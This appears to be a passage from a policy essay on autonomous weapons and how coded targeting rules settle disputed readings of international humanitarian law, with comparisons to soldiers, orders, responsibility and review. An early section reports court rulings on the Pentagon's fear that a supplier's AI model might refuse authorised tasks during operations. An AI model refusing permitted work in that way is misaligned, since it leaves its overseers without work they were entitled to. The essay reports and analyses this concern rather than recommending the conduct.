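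The department does not always follow that policy closely. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the department's AI projects. Four of them said the requirements for their projects did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The review's director also pointed out that the principles are in a memo, which does not have the force of a department instruction.

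Two courts have ruled on the dispute and reached opposite results. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a judge in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. It did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

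According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department also warned that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable. The same objection applies to a machine that holds fire whenever an expert has doubts.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) called a rehearing likely. Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and did not depend on which uses of an autonomous weapon the laws of war allow, so the department's own lawyers continue to make that judgement for its forces.

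## Whether human soldiers face the same problem

Government lawyers take sides on disputed law whenever they approve rules of engagement, and soldiers then act on the reading the lawyers chose. According to step (6) of the argument from disagreement, such a choice is a reason against fixing a rule set for machines. If so, it seems to be an equally good reason against orders, manuals and training courses, which no army could fight without. Anyone defending step (6) has to show why the choice is worse in a coded rule than in an order.

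### The case for treating them alike

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, and that no such soldier exists. He mainly compares how well soldiers and machines comply with the law, but he extends the comparison to unclear law. He accepts that machines will struggle in some settings to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but because the standard is so ambiguous, he sees no reason to think that soldiers do it any better. He cites George Lucas, who complains that the law leaves most of the troubling questions to the people who fight, who are then judged on their answers.

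The proportionality experiment supports him. The officers set very different limits for the same headquarters, so an army that leaves the decision to its officers does not get a single standard either.

Heller also denies that an autonomous weapon decides anything. It carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so whoever chose the class of targets has decided to kill. On this view, people who write a rule set are in the same position as people who give an order.

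MacIntosh, a philosopher, goes further and argues that the rule of law requires states to automate the law as far as they can. He thinks the purpose of the rule of law is for people to live by principles that officials apply impartially, but that human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. Fallible people would also write the machine's rules, but they could take their time, have judges, legislators and other programmers check their work, and consult groups with different perspectives. In one of his examples, a state wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use the weapons for revenge. He thinks the state might do better to send autonomous weapons that it had programmed itself.

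His argument can be extended to disputed law. An army could encode its reading of "direct part in hostilities", publish it, test it on a thousand invented cases before a war, and know that every unit would treat the electrician in the same way. Nobody can inspect a soldier's understanding of the phrase like that. Whoever wrote the code would be taking sides, as soldiers do, but other people could at least see which side they had taken.

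MacIntosh recognises that this works better if law consists of clear rules that officials apply literally, since a machine could administer such rules. If law is instead a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules should mean, only the routine parts, such as parking fines, are easy to automate. The rules that Melzer and Schmitt disagree about look more like the ambiguous kind.

### Rules fixed before the facts are known

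Critics answered Heller in a symposium on his article. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) ask whether programming a system beforehand, without knowing exactly what it will do, is the same as deciding to kill in the moment.

Heller had anticipated the question with examples of practices that don't require anyone to choose a particular target, and that militaries have used for decades without much ethical objection. A helicopter drops the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, and it seeks out any submarine within range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine fired on any submarine that sounded Soviet. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a suspected enemy position to make the enemy move or shoot back.

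Schwarz and Renic reply that the weapons critics worry about select targets using a much broader set of parameters than a torpedo does. They also think a soldier who fires at a suspected position is doing more than carrying out a standing order, because he understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it.

Standing orders do settle disputed questions in advance. The rules of engagement that let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles collecting the wounded were written before anyone had seen a particular vehicle. But a soldier who notices a doctor and two children in the van can ask over the radio whether the order was meant to cover it. Fuller would say she is reading the order in light of its purpose. A machine with the same rule will fire unless its designers anticipated a case like this one.

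Armies also set casualty thresholds in advance. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The threshold was set before the targets were known, but it determined only who would judge the attack. The secretary could still approve such strikes, and reportedly approved more than 50 and refused none. A machine could follow the same arrangement by referring such attacks to a person. If designers instead program it to hold fire whenever the expected civilian deaths exceed 30, or to attack whenever they are below 30, they are using the threshold to replace judgment about the attack, which the American rule did not do.

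Time pressure removes much of the difference between soldiers and software. Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) quotes an Israeli source on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as targets. The source said that personnel typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that it was a man. Schwarz and Renic describe users of an American system approving as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Nobody can reconsider the meaning of direct participation in that time. In such cases a human gives the final approval, but the software's developers have in effect already chosen how to interpret the term.

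Heller adds in his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that the law itself has a "machine logic". It sorts people and objects into paired categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, mostly by what an observer can see. He thinks this is why soldiers are able to comply. His account describes the undisputed rules well, but disputes tend to arise when visible signs don't settle the category, as when a man who was on guard last night is mending a fuse box today.

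The difference is therefore one of degree. It depends on the variety of situations the rule must cover and on whether anyone can reconsider the rule before it is used. It is small for a torpedo that hunts submarines for an hour, but large for a drone that spends a week looking for part-time fighters in a town.

### A hundred decisions on one question

Suppose the town has 100 part-time guards with identical duty rosters. Over a month, a different attacking soldier finds each guard once on a free day, and the cases are otherwise alike. Forty of the soldiers think the law allows them to fire, sixty think it does not, and each follows his or her own reading. The attackers could instead send machines that all use a single reading of the law.

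| Who decides | If the law protects the guards | If the law allows the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 soldiers with their own readings | 40 unlawful killings | 60 lawful targets go free |
| Machines that always attack | 100 unlawful killings | No lawful target goes free |
| Machines that never attack | No unlawful killings | 100 lawful targets go free |

Letting a lawful target go is a military cost but not a breach of IHL.

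Variety in the soldiers' readings of the law does not reduce the average number of mistakes. If the designers picked their reading by asking one of the hundred soldiers at random, there would be a 40 per cent chance that the machines always attacked. If the law in fact protects the guards, the expected number of unlawful killings is 0.4 × 100 = 40, the same as with the soldiers, although the machines would kill either all of the guards or none. If the designers have a better method than random choice for finding the right reading, the uniform rule will lead to fewer mistakes on average than the soldiers would make.

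The spread of outcomes matters when the hundredth mistake does more damage than the first. If the guards are also the town's only electricians, and the hospital needs fifty of them to keep its power on, the soldiers' disagreement leaves sixty alive. Under the uniform rule there is a 40 per cent chance that none survive. Variation in the soldiers' decisions can also produce evidence. The army can watch what the sixty spared guards do next, and if hardly any return to the gate, that tells it something about the threat they pose on their free days. If machines attack every guard, the army has no spared guards to observe.

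Variety also helps if the soldiers are responding to a real difference that the rule omits. For example, if the forty guards whom the soldiers attacked had taken their rifles home and the others had not, a uniform rule that ignored the rifles would be cruder than the soldiers' judgement.

If the cases are identical and the law contains no right answer, there is little reason to prefer the soldiers' varied decisions. Two brothers with the same roster may meet different patrols on the same morning, and one may die because the patrol he met read Article 51(3) more permissively. A uniform rule would treat them alike, which is a real gain. But if that rule is to attack, equal treatment means also killing the sixty guards whom the soldiers would have spared.

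MacIntosh discusses a way to give machines this variety, imagining a computer judge that picks at random among the defensible interpretations of a case and then assembles precedents for its pick. He thinks people who did not know about the random choice might find the verdicts plausible. An army could likewise program its drones to attack each guard with a probability of 40 per cent, which would reproduce the soldiers' average. Few people would defend that program, which suggests that a mixture of verdicts has little value in itself and that people value the chance that each soldier had a reason.

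The example also exaggerates how varied soldiers are. If their commander orders them to treat part-time guards as lawful targets all week, perhaps 95 of the hundred will attack, and the army's mistakes will be nearly as uniform as a machine's. The same happens when a whole army learns the law from one manual. Software still goes further, because it has no equivalent of the five soldiers who refuse. A supplier may also sell the same definition to several armies, which may use it for years in wars that its authors never considered.

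### Refusing an order and changing a mind

Schwarz and Renic think something valuable disappears when no human makes the decision to kill, and Shany and Shereshevsky likewise value a soldier's freedom to spare a lawful target. Heller discusses an episode that Walzer recounts from Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that they could shoot him. They talked it over and scared him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller thinks the sergeant had a point. Soldiers cannot know what a man they spare will do later, and if enough of them refuse to kill lawful targets, their side will lose, which is a bad result if it is defending itself against aggression.

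The law plainly allowed the soldiers at Anzio to fire, and they did not doubt this. But refusal matters to the argument from disagreement because it lets a person who reads the law differently from whoever gave an order act on that reading.

Yet soldiers have the least legal protection when they refuse an order because of a disputed reading of the law. Military law in many countries requires them to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but an order to attack the electrician on his day off is not, because competent lawyers would defend it. A soldier who refused that order could be punished. She has more room to resist informally, by asking for confirmation or reporting that she is unsure, and her question may reach a legal adviser who changes the order for everyone. A hundred drones will not send such a query unless engineers have built in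 a way to do so.

Routine can also keep soldiers from raising doubts. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, place autonomous weapons in a long history of systematic killing and argue that authorisation and routine harm the people who carry out the killing. Someone approving 80 targets an hour is unlikely to ask for a second opinion. Soldiers also depart from their orders for reasons other than mercy. Heller stresses fear, anger and exhaustion, any of which may lead a soldier to fire on someone whom both sides of the legal dispute would protect.

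MacIntosh's account of law complicates his own case for automation. He writes that knowing what law is includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, and that a robot that obeyed blindly would not fully understand it. He concludes that a machine might need to deliberate about its actions and justify them, as a person can. But a machine that decides for itself when to make exceptions no longer offers the simple uniformity that made coded rules attractive, and two such machines might disagree.

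Software is easier to change than an army's habits. If the defence ministry decides to spare part-time guards on their free days, an update could reach every drone overnight, while some soldiers would go on doing what they had learned in training. But the ministry has to be persuaded first, and soldiers' objections might help persuade it. An army that replaces soldiers with drones would need to get those objections from elsewhere, for example by having people outside the unit review a sample of attacks and giving them the authority to suspend the rule.

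### Who answers for the reading

A commander who orders attacks on part-time guards makes a legal choice that others can trace to her. If, three years earlier, a contractor's engineer wrote the software's definition of who may be attacked, the commander may not know that there was a choice to make.

Heller thinks critics exaggerate the problem. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. The programmer could be guilty of aiding a war crime even if the officer is not. Having more people involved may make it more likely that at least one of them knew. If nobody knew, nobody is criminally responsible, but the same is true of human mistakes. A soldier who fires on an ambulance because he honestly believes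 it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if he was grossly negligent. Heller concludes that such gaps in criminal responsibility count against machines only if they are larger than the gaps with soldiers.

Bo agrees that the human gap exists but does not accept it as a baseline. She argues that people and machines now make targeting errors together, so comparing them is misleading. Control is spread among programmers, the workers who label training data, reviewers and users. Courts may overlook this and blame the nearest human. She cites research on aviation accidents, which found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The soldier with 20 seconds per target could be in the same position.

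Diffuse responsibility is much older than these systems. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe how everyone involved in an ordinary air strike can feel blameless. The officer who estimated the casualties felt pressure from the commander, and the commander believed the strike was "within acceptable thresholds". *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) puts the blame on the institution, as its title indicates. Its list of tragedies begins with a 2015 American strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, which the United States called a "tragic incident", and a 2021 American strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, which it called a "tragic mistake". The third is an apparent American strike on an Iranian primary school in March 2026, which killed at least 175 people.

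These cases mostly concern mistakes of fact, such as mistaking one uniform for another. A programmer who installs Melzer's definition of direct participation, or Schmitt's, has instead chosen one side of a legal dispute. To convict him, a prosecutor would have to show that an interpretation defended by respected lawyers was wrong, and that the programmer had the guilty state of mind the crime requires. In practice, responsibility for a disputed interpretation will therefore usually mean having to explain and defend it to a parliament, a court or the public.

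Nobody can do that if they can't see that a choice was made. Bo mentions targeting software that could mark a person as a combatant based on frequent changes of phone number and other indicators. Whoever selected that indicator took a view on who may be attacked, but colleagues could easily have mistaken the selection for a technical decision about data. Rules of engagement can also be secret and badly drafted, but people can at least recognise them as rules about whom to attack, and officers in the chain of command approve them. Moving the choice into software can take it away from the people responsible for it.

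### From the differences to a policy

None of these differences supports a ban by itself. An army without autonomous weapons would still apply one reading of the law to the electrician, through an order, and its mistakes would still be fairly uniform. Schwarz and Renic object that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, which could support a ban. But that objection would apply even if every lawyer agreed about the electrician, so it is a separate argument. Heller considers it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons on such grounds if they would cause fewer civilian casualties.

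The case for limits is stronger, and Heller accepts part of it. In his rejoinder, he says an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the state deploying it shows that it can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks such weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. Good evidence may be hard to get. Schwarz and Renic point out that one of his figures, a success rate of nearly 95 per cent in recognising weapons, came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

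Heller's test, like any test of a trained model, also requires agreed correct answers. The state could show that its drone recognises the electrician more reliably than a soldier does, but not that attacking him on his day off complies with the law. A state that bears the burden of proof therefore cannot meet that burden in such cases, which is a reason to limit the machines to targets whose status nobody disputes.

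Given the hundred decisions, the army could set a less restrictive limit and let its machines make no more than ten attacks under a disputed reading before a person with enough time reviewed them. If the law protects the guards and the reviewer recognises this, ten people will have died unlawfully instead of a hundred. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, notes that most policy proposals for AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on human control or judgement, and argues that policymakers need a careful classification of its forms. A review after ten attacks differs greatly from a 20-second approval of each one.

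Such a review is of little use unless the army can change the rule, so the argument for limits also supports making the rules revisable. The machine would have to record which definition it applied in each attack. Otherwise, the reviewers could not tell whether the deaths resulted from the disputed definition or from a faulty camera.

MacIntosh's own argument partly supports disclosure, since judges and outside groups cannot check a reading of the law they have never seen. But full disclosure would help the enemy, who could schedule his guards around the attackers' definition or keep his headquarters where an attack would just exceed their casualty limit. An army could publish its legal definitions and keep its numerical thresholds secret, much as the United States publishes its Law of War Manual but not all of its rules of engagement. The commander who launches the weapon would need to know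 both, because she cannot answer for a reading of the law she does not know she is applying.
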